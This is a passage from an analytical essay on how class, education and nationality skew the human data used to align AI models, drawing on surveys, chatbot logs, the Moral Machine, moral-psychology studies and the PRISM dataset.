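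The published demographics don't include the evaluators' education or income. Nearly three quarters of the evaluators were men, and none of those from India or Brazil were 60 or over. Agarwal and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of this skew by asking evaluators about the country instead of their own views. Coyne would accept well-informed observers as a source of evidence about a community, but it is doubtful that a group of mostly young men who do paid online studies knows the values of elderly farm workers well. The test couldn't be run in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

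### The country as the unit

The more people within a country differ, the less a national average represents them. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, combined 558 studies of work-related values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. The World Values Survey covers much more than work, so the share of variation within countries may be different in its data.

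A classifier can identify a person's country so well, even though most of the variation is within countries, because small differences add up over many questions. If two countries are the same size and nationality explains 20% of the variation on a question, nationality is a poor guide to a person's answer. But if the answers in each country follow a bell curve, guessing someone's country from that one answer still works about 69% of the time. With 16 such questions whose answers are independent, it works about 98% of the time.

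Education accounts for some of the variation within countries. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) More educated people had values closer to those of Western countries. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that the difference between more and less educated people in similarity to the United States was significant in 70% of the countries. It gives the example of Russia, where graduates were much closer to Americans than less-educated people were. So a developer who recruits graduates in 20 countries will tend to get less cultural variety than the number of countries suggests.

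White and Muthukrishna didn't find the same pattern for income. But Taras told Quartz that income predicts a person's cultural values better than nationality does (*Why you shouldn't identify your colleagues with their home country*). Both could be right, because income might affect values without making them more or less Western.

A model that ignored nationality would lose information about people's values, perhaps more now than in the past. *Is modernization widening cultural differences* reports that differences between countries on 40 values in the World Values Survey grew by 28% from 1981 to 2022. Differences also grew among the countries that took part throughout.

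PLURAL keeps each respondent's answers and profile, so its data could be divided more finely than by country. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model per country, which groups the Indian man who left primary school with Indian graduates. Researchers could instead train separate models on respondents with more and less schooling. Forty people would supply about 8,200 triplets, more than the 5,000 that reduced the Indian model's error by 18.1%. Testing these models would require a standard other than GLOBE, which has scores only for managers.

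## Recorded conduct: chatbot prompts and the Moral Machine

Surveys depend on what people say about themselves, but people don't always act on what they say. Researchers can also look at what people do, such as what they buy or what they ask a chatbot. Economists call this revealed preference and usually trace it to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If a shopper buys one item when they could have afforded another, the purchase is evidence that they preferred the item they bought.

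Conduct can mislead in two ways, though. First, some people's conduct is never recorded, which is another case of coverage error. A supermarket's loyalty-card data, for instance, contains nothing about people who pay cash at a market stall. Second, people's choices depend on their means as well as their values.

### Purchases and the means to make them

Two hypothetical shoppers would each give up to 1% of their monthly income for humanely produced food, which costs 30 more a month. The richer shopper, who earns 10,000, would pay up to 100 extra and buys the food, while the poorer one, who earns 1,000, would pay up to 10 extra and doesn't. Someone looking only at their receipts would conclude that only the richer shopper cares about animals, even though both are willing to give up the same share of their income.

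Receipts can even rank people in the wrong order. Someone who earns 10,000 and would give up 0.4% of it for the food will spend up to 40, while someone who earns 1,000 and would give up 2% will spend up to 20. If the price is between 20 and 40, only the first person buys the food, although the second would give up a larger share of their income.

A researcher who also knew the shoppers' incomes could draw the safer but much weaker conclusion that the richer shopper would give up at least 0.3% of their income and the poorer one less than 3%. The two shoppers could both be willing to give up the same share, such as 1%.

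Weighting doesn't solve this problem, because purchases can misrepresent poorer shoppers even when the data includes the right number of them. If half of the population earns 10,000, the other half earns 1,000, and everyone would give up 1% of their income for better treatment of farm animals, even a perfect sample of receipts suggests that the poorer half doesn't care about it.

Poverty may also change what people want. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people who live with hardship for a long time often learn to want only what they can get, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. One of Nussbaum's examples is a woman in southern India who carried bricks for decades, for less pay than men, and didn't protest. Her conduct would suggest that she found unequal pay acceptable. If her preferences had adapted, she might also say so when asked.

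The philosopher Uma Narayan replies that outsiders are too quick to treat compliance as a distorted preference. She describes veiled women in a strict religious community in Delhi, many of whom dislike parts of the practice but comply because they would lose a great deal by refusing. The brick carrier may similarly have thought her pay unfair but accepted it because she needed the job. In that case she is like the poorer shopper, whose values are intact but who can't afford to act on them.

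A developer who takes a poor person's choices at face value may teach a model that poor people are content with very little, but dismissing those choices as adaptations to poverty excludes people who were already hard to reach. Conduct alone can't show which interpretation is right in a particular case, so it helps to record what options the person had.

### Who asks chatbots for what

AI companies hold an enormous record of conduct in their chat logs. Unlike the paid comparisons used to train reward models, these conversations mostly come from people using chatbots for their own purposes. But the logs don't usually include the user's income or class.

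For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people through Prolific, nearly all of them native English speakers living in Britain or the United States. They asked for the last ten questions or requests that each person had put to a chatbot, and collected 6,482 prompts. They measured status with the MacArthur scale, a picture of a ladder on which people choose the rung that matches their position in society. Rungs 1 to 3 counted as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. The first round of the main survey attracted mostly middle-class people, so the team recruited another 380 from the two ends of the ladder.

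The ladder measures where people think they stand, which may not match their income. A teacher surrounded by bankers might choose a low rung, and people tend to place themselves near the middle. The team chose the ladder anyway because perceived status affects behaviour, and also collected details such as education, occupation and housing.

People on higher rungs used chatbots more often. Bassignana and colleagues call this association strong, but that seems too generous. A common measure of strength is Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly:

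V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

Here χ² is the team's test statistic (67.79), N is the number of people (997) and k is the number of classes (3). V is about 0.18, a modest association.

Middle-class and upper-class participants used chatbots more for work and study, including editing, summarising, coding and analysing data. Lower-class participants used them more for entertainment, brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation. The same formula gives a V of only about 0.10 for these tasks. Even that figure is unreliable, because participants could tick several tasks and the test treats each tick as coming from a different person.

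The team also found differences in how people wrote:

| Feature of the prompts | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Average concreteness of words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Share with a greeting, "please" or thanks | 6.34% | 5.08% | 4.29% |
| Share with technical jargon | 3.32% | 4.16% | 4.94% |

Upper-class users wrote significantly shorter and slightly more abstract prompts than lower-class users. The differences in greetings and jargon weren't statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents the greetings as a sign that lower-class users treat chatbots more like people.

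All three classes asked about health, translation and writing. Lower-class participants asked financial questions such as "What is the best way to reduce my debt", while upper-class participants asked ones such as "how long should I invest for?" Travel plans and inclusivity formed distinct topics only among the upper class.

### Inferring values from chat logs

The questions about debt and investment resemble the shoppers' receipts. A person with debts and a person with savings may want financial security equally, but a system that labelled their values from these prompts might record thrift for the first and ambition for the second. The prompts about inclusivity are also ambiguous. One asks how to create "a more inclusive environment for all genders", which could reflect the user's own conviction or a task their manager set. People whose jobs don't involve such tasks have less reason to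 ask, whatever they believe.

Frequency of use creates a separate bias. Suppose a log covers 100 lower-class users who each send two prompts a week and 100 upper-class users who each send eight. The lower-class users make up half the users but supply only 20% of the prompts. Giving each user equal weight would correct this, but the data would still exclude people who never use a chatbot.

Correcting for class would require knowing each user's class, which is hard to infer from prompts. Bassignana and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict class from the words in a prompt. It scored 39 out of 100 on a measure that weights each class equally, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest class. A stronger model that read a user's whole history would presumably do better, but inferring people's class without asking them raises privacy concerns.

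A developer might instead try to fill the gap by having a model write as poorer users would. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would work. The team gave four models the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions to complete. The models adapted their style only slightly to the writer's class, and they tended to imitate upper-class style better. When the prompt stated the writer's class, the models exaggerated the difference in word length. The team inferred class from topics, such as poverty for the lower class and golf or sailing for the upper class, so it probably put some writers in the wrong group. The study measured only style, so a model might still get people's opinions right.

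*The AI Gap* probably understates the differences in the general population, because its participants were all comfortable enough online to do paid surveys. They also chose which prompts to share, and may have held back embarrassing ones.

Gülen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases the world’s largest study on global AI attitudes* that Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries, in 70 languages, in a single week. But a list of countries doesn't show which people in each country use chatbots. The 2026 survey of American AI users described earlier found that use rises steeply with education. If the same is true elsewhere, logs from 159 countries could still come mainly from graduates, whose values tend to be closer to those of Western countries. *The AI Gap* is only a partial guide to income, because it measured perceived status in two rich countries.

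### Anthropic's study of 309,815 conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measures the values that Claude expresses rather than those its users hold. The team sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a business plan. It drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude then marked which of 339 values appeared in its own replies.

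The team condensed these labels into four scales, which together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. On the scale from warmth to rigour, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. The team suspects that uneven training data may be one cause.

Claude also labelled users' values, but only so the team could control for them, along with the task and topic. The Hindi result therefore means that Claude is warmer in Hindi when users make similar requests and express similar values, not that Hindi speakers value warmth more than Russian speakers do. The sample isn't a cross-section of users, because it gives the twentieth most common language as much weight as English. The published results also don't include users' income or education.

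An earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), describes the values expressed by both users and Claude. People who asked for advice about their wellbeing or relationships expressed values such as self-improvement, and Claude typically responded with values related to empathy. A developer who treated whole conversations as evidence of what users value would therefore partly be measuring Claude's values.

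Outside researchers have some access to this kind of data. In a pilot that began in February 2026, they wrote fixed questions, and Anthropic had Claude read samples of conversations and answer them. They could presumably ask what each user seems to care about, but many conversations give no indication of how much the user earns.

### The Moral Machine's 40 million choices

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016, avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same kind of choice. Visitors see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and decide who should die. For example, the car might kill three elderly pedestrians if it stays on course, or three passengers, including a boy, if it swerves. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people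 in 233 countries and territories.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. The site randomly varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, so the team could estimate the effect of each one separately. The team measured each effect as a difference between two probabilities. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones. Since visitors had to spare one group or the other, they spared the young about 75% of the time. They also tended to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

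Social status had a weaker but clear effect. Awad and colleagues measured it by comparing homeless people with business executives, and visitors tended to spare the executives. The team stresses that it doesn't endorse this preference.

Clicking on a picture in the Moral Machine costs nothing, so a visitor's income can't stop them from choosing what they prefer. But visitors also give nothing up, which makes their choices less like real conduct. The Moral Machine team later described the data as stated preferences, based on hypothetical choices.

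Other researchers have used the choices as training data. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to build an automated system that combines their preferences to choose between outcomes. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines whether a related method, which averages people's preferences, is fair to the groups within a population. Suppose that 70% of voters would spare an executive over a homeless person, and 30% have the opposite preference, equally strongly. If the system scores these preferences as +1 and −1, the average is +0.4, so the car spares the executive every time, rather than 70% of the time.

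### Checking the volunteers against the census

The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers who found it because it had spread widely online. An optional survey at the end of a session asked about their backgrounds. Only 27% of the people who gave their details were women, and most respondents had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s.

Awad and colleagues compared their American respondents with those in the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. The Moral Machine sample had too many men and young people. The team then weighted the respondents to match official figures for sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers, which was the second smallest before weighting.

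This is good evidence that the main American results don't depend on the sample having too many young men. But it covers only one country, and it still relies on the assumption that the volunteers think like other people in their groups.

The team also compared respondents with low and high incomes, and with less and more education. All the groups leaned the same way on all nine factors. In a regression that included six personal characteristics, none made a sizeable difference to any preference. So on these questions, a sample with a better mix of incomes might well have produced much the same results.

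The income comparison is an imperfect test of poverty, however. Awad and colleagues defined low income as less than $10,000 a year and high income as more than $80,000, in every country. Because so many respondents were in their 20s, the low-income group probably includes many students who expect to earn far more later. It may contain very few people who have been poor for most of their lives.

Larger differences appeared between countries. Visitors from poorer countries and from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The team suggests that these visitors were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. Another possibility is that they live in places with few safe crossings, where obeying the rules takes a long detour. Visitors from more unequal countries also more strongly preferred sparing executives over homeless people.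 But national samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, and a small group of volunteers may not represent its country well.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers shouldn't treat their data as conclusive. They add that the sample is arguably close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" likely to adopt driverless cars early. But the cars will also share the road with people who could never afford one, and pedestrians have at least as much at stake in the rules as passengers do.

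### What people choose when they can choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the Moral Machine's format had shaped its results. Their main study had 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, recruited through Prolific to match each country's mix of age, sex and ethnicity. About half of the participants had to choose which of two groups a car should save. Their answers closely matched the original results, which suggests that the Moral Machine's self-selected sample hadn't badly distorted the overall pattern in these two countries.

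The other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so on every question about personal features. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Among those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Changing the question therefore affected the results far more than changing the sample.

The researchers didn't match the samples on income or education, and their checks for careless answers may have removed some people with less schooling. They excluded 647 of 2,999 participants for failing at least one check. For one check, participants had to set three sliders, with the second "evenly divisible by 10" and higher than the first. A person who struggles with arithmetic or written instructions could fail this check while paying full attention.

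In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues point out that the equality option left out the word "kill", which made it sound nicer than the others. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the option to mention killing, and support for it fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. The second study also used a different online panel, which could explain some of the fall. Equality still remained popular, and 84.7% of participants wanted cars to ignore social status.

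Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could move nine sliders to show how much each factor ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the preferences for saving more lives and younger lives remained strong. The only clear difference was on social status, where visitors' decisions had favoured executives over homeless people but the most common slider choice was to treat the two equally.

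The team interprets the decisions as a sign of implicit bias and thinks the visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. A system trained only on the 40 million decisions would learn that bias. Nobody recorded how many visitors were homeless, but probably very few were.

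## Class and moral judgement in Brazil and the United States

Income and education made little difference to how the Moral Machine's visitors answered. A much smaller and older study, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993), found a very large class difference, but it was about offensive acts rather than fatal ones. It tested whether people call an act immoral when it hurts nobody. Some psychologists held that morality is about harm, rights and justice in every culture, while others thought that in many cultures it also covers matters such as respect and purity.

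The team wrote five stories that were meant to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In the last story, which only adults heard, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

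Interviewers read the stories to 360 people in Recife in Brazil's poor north-east, Porto Alegre in its richer south, and Philadelphia. Each city had four groups of 30: high-status adults, low-status adults, high-status children and low-status children, with status meaning socioeconomic status. The high-status adults were university students. The low-status adults in Recife were people at a night school. In Porto Alegre they were maids, gardeners and other manual workers, and in Philadelphia they were passers-by outside a McDonald's in a poor part of the city. The adults were aged 19 to 26 and the children 10 to 12.

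After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong, why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the person, and whether someone should stop or punish it. The last question described one country where people often do this and another where they never do. A person who said that one of the two customs was bad, rather than that both were fine, counted as thinking the act wrong everywhere. These are the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories:

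| Group | Wrong in some way | Stop or punish it | Wrong everywhere | Someone is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 91% | 63% | 70% | 40% |
| Recife, students | 63% | 35% | 26% | 41% |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 78% | 57% | 64% | 51% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 59% | 34% | 29% | 35% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 85% | 63% | 63% | 34% |
| Philadelphia, students | 40% | 19% | 14% | 28% |

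Low-status adults and students in the same city differed by an average of 43 percentage points in how often they called the acts wrong everywhere, while Brazil and the United States differed by only about 9 points. The gap was especially wide for the kissing story in Philadelphia, where 80% of the low-status adults and 17% of the students called the act wrong everywhere.

Among the children, however, the class gap averaged 29 points and the national gap 31, so nationality mattered about as much as class. Philadelphia's education board had banned the kissing story, so one group of children heard a substitute, but leaving that story out makes little difference. Haidt later summarised the study as showing much more variation by class within nations than between Brazil and the United States, which is true of the adults but not of the children.

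### What students alone would have shown

The 90 students called 23% of the acts wrong everywhere, with modest differences between the cities, while the 90 low-status adults called 66% of the same acts wrong everywhere. A researcher who interviewed only the students would probably have concluded that young adults in both countries mostly limit morality to harm. Haidt and colleagues warn that research on students gives "an exaggerated impression of cultural uniformity", because students in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their poorer neighbours.

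The size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution. The study compared only two extremes, so it doesn't show how the average resident of any of these cities would answer. The students may have been unusual even among well-off people, and the team suggests that the students' morality might broaden after university.

Status also coincided with race in Philadelphia, where all the high-status participants were white and all the low-status ones were Black. Race can't be the whole explanation, though, because everyone in Porto Alegre was white and the class gap there was still 35 points. The Porto Alegre workers had jobs in the homes of students who took part, so some may have given whatever answer sounded most respectable. The children's answers are a useful check on this, because the team recruited the children through public and private schools in all three cities. In each city, the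 poorer children were more likely to call the acts wrong.

### Did people really see no harm?

If poorer people thought the acts did more damage, the two classes could share the same morality and disagree only about the facts. An earlier study had this problem. People in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar condemned a widow for eating fish. Americans saw no victim and thought the rule against it was arbitrary. But people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish would stimulate her sexual appetite, and that she would act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit, so they did see a victim.

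Haidt and colleagues found no significant difference between classes or cities in how often adults said that someone was hurt. Only 13% of answers named a victim other than the person doing the act. In cases where adults said that the act hurt nobody but would bother them to see, low-status adults called it universally wrong 76% of the time in Recife, 79% in Porto Alegre and 60% in Philadelphia. The figures for students were 33%, 28% and 10%.

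The team also checked whether the answer about harm or the answer about being bothered went together more often with calling an act wrong everywhere. Among the students and the high-status Philadelphia children, the answer about harm matched that judgement in 66% of cases and the answer about being bothered in 55%. In the low-status groups and among the high-status Recife children, the figures were 56% for harm and 70% for being bothered. Haidt and colleagues conclude that feelings such as disgust can lead directly to moral condemnation, but that some groups have learned not to condemn an act unless they can point to a victim.

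Later critics have doubted that people see such stories as harmless. Kurt Gray, one of the two researchers who retested the Moral Machine, has argued that people tend to perceive harm in whatever they condemn, even if nobody else sees a victim. Some of the 1993 answers fit this view. Most adults thought the kissing might hurt someone, for example by damaging the siblings' sexual development. One child, struggling to explain what was wrong with cutting up the flag, said that it might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues treat such reasons as excuses people invent after condemning something, but on Gray's account they would be signs of a real, if vague, sense of danger.

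The comparison of "harmless" cases can't settle this, because it relies on what people said when asked if anyone was hurt. If poorer participants more often sensed a harm that they couldn't put into words, the team would have counted those cases as harmless. Even then, a dataset made only from the students' answers would not show how strongly the poorer participants objected.

### Psychology's narrow samples

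Most psychologists at the time would have missed the class gap because they mainly studied students. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a survey of leading psychology journals in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In the journal that published the dog story, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

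A narrow sample is a problem only if the people left out think differently from those included. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) discusses a paper whose second claim is that people from WEIRD (rich, educated, Western) societies are often outliers, including in their sense of fairness. It describes this claim as more controversial than the first.

Some of the evidence on fairness came from experiments Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Students in rich countries typically offer 40% to 50%. In the small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon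 to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Within each society, a player's wealth poorly predicted their offer, so the class gap in Haidt's study doesn't appear everywhere or on every question.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychology's samples are too narrow but doubt that the games reveal deep differences. People may just understand the situation differently. One player might treat the money as a windfall to share and another as a gift that creates a debt. The survey question about bribery had the same problem.

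### Sacrificing one person to save five

The stories from 1993 had no obvious victims. In *For Whom Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, Côté, Piff and Willer (2013) looked for class differences in how people judge acts that clearly hurt someone. They expected richer people to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge an act by the total good it does, because earlier studies had found that they felt less empathy.

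Researchers recruited 277 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and measured their class with six statements such as "I don't need to worry too much about paying my bills." Participants then judged two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley threatened five workers. In the first, they could save the five by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. In the second, they could hit a switch that sent the trolley towards a single worker. Overall, 32% approved of pushing the stranger and 69% of hitting the switch.

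Richer participants were more likely to approve of the push. Each extra point on the seven-point class scale multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.5, which would raise a 32% chance of approving to about 41%. Class made no significant difference to the switch. The Moral Machine's dilemmas, in which a car swerves from one group to another, are more like the switch than the push, which may be one reason income mattered so little in that study.

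In a second experiment, 229 people made a choice that they believed had small real stakes. Each could take up to five raffle entries from one stranger, and for every entry taken, three other strangers would get two each. People with higher incomes took slightly more (a correlation of 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), partly because they felt less empathy for the stranger who lost entries. Taking entries isn't obviously the worse choice, since it gave the group far more in total.

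The results have been only partly replicated. FORRT's *For whom do the ends justify the means?*, an entry in a replication database, lists one follow-up paper, by Babcock and colleagues in 2017. Their first attempt didn't find the effect, but their second produced a pattern consistent with the original.

Tutic, Haiser and Krumpal (2024), in *Social class and moral judgment*, point out a further problem. A person might approve of pushing the stranger because they care a lot about saving five lives, or because they have little objection to killing one. To separate these motives, Tutic and colleagues gave 2,515 Germans five pairs of dilemmas. In one version of each, the harmful act doesn't do enough good to justify it, so almost any moral outlook should reject it. In the other version it prevents something worse, so only people who object to the harm itself should reject it. If a person rejects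 a share p₁ of the first kind and p₂ of the second, their two scores are

U = p₁ − p₂ and D = p₂ / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person responds to consequences. D measures how firmly they refuse to do harm, which philosophers call a deontological outlook. Someone who rejects four of the five acts that do too little good and two of the five that prevent something worse has a U of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and a D of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

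Class had a correlation of 0.043 with U and −0.101 with D, so richer and better-educated people were slightly less opposed to doing harm and hardly any more concerned with consequences. Class accounted for only about 1% of the variation in D and 0.2% in U. Differences in empathy didn't explain the result for D. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and class differences might be larger among people who avoid such panels, but those found here were much smaller than the ones in Haidt's study. The class of the respondents might therefore make little difference to a dataset of dilemmas about saving lives, but more to one about disrespect or disgust.

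### Which class is more generous?

Research on generosity has changed in a similar way. Piff, Côté and three colleagues reported in *Having less, giving more* (2010) that lower-class people were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful. The four experiments had about 80 to 155 participants each.

Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, used large national surveys to test the idea that lower-class people are more prosocial (more inclined to help others), and mostly found the opposite. In data on 32,090 American households, the odds of giving anything to charity roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in social class, measured by income and education. Data on 9,363 German households showed almost the same pattern. None of the eight studies, which also covered volunteering, everyday help and trust in strangers, found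 that lower-class people were more prosocial.

They also explain why some earlier surveys had made the poor look more generous. Those surveys compared the share of income people gave, but only among people who gave something. Suppose that two out of ten poor households give 4% of their income and eight out of ten rich households give 2%. Poor donors then give twice as large a share as rich donors, but the average across all households is 0.8% for the poor and 1.6% for the rich. In the American data, higher-class donors likewise gave a smaller share of their income than other donors, but higher-class households as a whole gave a larger share.

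Surveys of donations rely on people's own reports. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this by delivering envelopes to the wrong homes, chosen at random from expensive and cheap housing, and recording who passed them on. The residents didn't know they were in a study, so nobody could volunteer or decline. Higher status did not predict less helpful behaviour.

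*Social class and prosociality* (2025) combines 471 studies with 2.3 million participants in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065. The correlation was 0.079 for behaviour that required people to give something up and 0.039 for stated intentions. It was also lower when nobody was watching (0.016), although few studies tested this. In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, lead author Wu (2025) takes the difference between behaviour and intentions to mean that the classes differ mainly in their ability to help.

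A developer who inferred values from donation records could therefore make the same mistake as with the shoppers' receipts and conclude that poorer people care less about others.

In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) reanalysed 245 of the 471 studies and found that the correlation between class and helping also depends on the situation. It was 0.12 where helping cost money and didn't involve meeting the person in need, as with most charitable donations. Where people dealt directly with the person in need, it was 0.02, whether or not helping cost money. They suggest that poorer people, who often depend on one another, feel more obliged to help someone in front of them, and that this roughly cancels out the effect of having less money.

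### When a person's circumstances change

All these comparisons are between different people, so they can't show whether someone's values would change if they became richer or poorer. Weighting value data by income assumes that a person's answers belong with their current income group, which may be wrong for someone like the laid-off journalist earning $15 an hour.

PsyPost's *Study finds the less well off are more opposed to harmful anti-social* describes research by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau in which people briefly led to feel less wealthy judged harmful acts more severely. Their judgements of harmless acts didn't change. If that result is right, the class differences found in 1993 over harmless but disgusting or disrespectful acts probably have more to do with upbringing and schooling than with feeling short of money.

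Experiments of this kind have a mixed record, however. Piff and colleagues (2012) used a similar technique in one of seven studies linking higher class to unethical behaviour. Korndörfer and colleagues cite a calculation that, even if the effects were real, seven studies of that size had about a 2% chance of all detecting them. This suggests that some less successful results went unreported.

Stark and colleagues also ran an experiment with 958 people that varied participants' resources and whether they depended on the person who needed help. They present it as evidence that both affect helping, but resources handed out in an experiment are a poor substitute for losing a job. The German panel they used elsewhere in their research interviewed people in 2010, 2015 and 2020, so it could show what happens to the same person as their income rises or falls, but their analysis didn't separate such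 changes from differences between people.

Lottery wins are closer to a real test, because luck decides which players become richer. The economists Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald compared the views of British lottery winners before and after they won. Winners tended to move towards supporting the political right and become less egalitarian, more so after larger wins. Lottery players aren't a cross-section of the public, and support for a party is only a rough sign of moral values. Winners are also adults who have usually finished their education, so the study can't show how the maids and gardeners of Porto Alegre would have judged the stories if they had grown up in the homes where they worked.

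## PRISM and Community Alignment: recruiting a wider range of raters

Haidt and colleagues recruited their poorer participants in person. Researchers who collect preference data for chatbots usually recruit online, which is cheaper but limits who can take part. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were built to include a much wider range of raters than the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT. The Community Alignment research also found that a wide range of raters isn't enough if the answers they choose between are all alike.

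### PRISM's 1,500 participants

In *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe 8,011 conversations between people and 21 language models. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a chatbot should behave. Most then had about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were meant to reflect their values, and two were meant to cover something that people around them disagree on. In the published version, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 61% of conversations are about values or controversies.

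Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The dataset links each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the participant, so researchers can see which people preferred which answers.

All participants came from Prolific and earned £9 an hour. For the United States and Britain, the team used samples that Prolific matches to a simplified census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere it ran separate studies for individual countries, with quotas to stop a few countries from dominating their regions. Participants had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born, but the team kept data from the 12% who turned out to live in a different country.

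Quotas could only allocate places among people already on Prolific. Of the 100,585 workers who met both conditions, 69% lived in the United States or Britain, and all 6,584 in Africa lived in South Africa. PRISM's often-quoted figure of 75 countries counts countries of birth, 23 of which had one participant each. Participants lived in only 38 countries. Nobody reported living in China, Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil or India, and the nine participants born in India had apparently all moved abroad.

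These are the participants' education and employment:

| Highest education | Share | Employment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate or professional degree | 16.1% | Working full-time | 47.5% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42.5% | Working part-time | 17.7% |
| Some university, no degree | 15.7% | Student | 12.7% |
| Vocational | 8.3% | Unemployed, looking for work | 7.5% |
| Completed secondary school | 13.9% | Retired | 6.9% |
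| Did not complete secondary school | 2.9% | Homemaker, or not looking for work | 6.1% |
| Preferred not to say | 0.6% | Preferred not to say | 1.5% |

About 59% of PRISM's 1,500 participants had a degree, compared with 17 of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey. PRISM includes 113 people who were looking for work, but only 43 who hadn't finished secondary school, and its survey had no question about income. The American and British samples were matched to census data, but not on education, so even they may have too many graduates.

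The task also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who get online only by phone, however good their English.

Gaps like these can matter a lot on particular topics. A model trained on PRISM's ratings would learn about the Israel–Palestine conflict, one of the dataset's most common subjects, from an unbalanced group. PRISM includes 47 participants born in Israel and 31 Muslims, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it has very few people from other Middle Eastern or Muslim countries.

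### How PRISM's results depend on who takes part

Kirk and colleagues first tested whether different people raise different subjects. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, and the team estimated how sex, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of choosing each one. Of 638 possible links, 73 were statistically significant at the 1% level, when chance would produce about six. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel, and less about looking for a job, than people under 25. People in almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

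Raters' backgrounds influenced the topics they raised but didn't determine them. When the team grouped messages that were nearly identical in meaning, 84% of the groups had at least as varied a mix of authors as expected from a random draw. In one such group, 14 people asked "Does God exist?", and half of them were religious.

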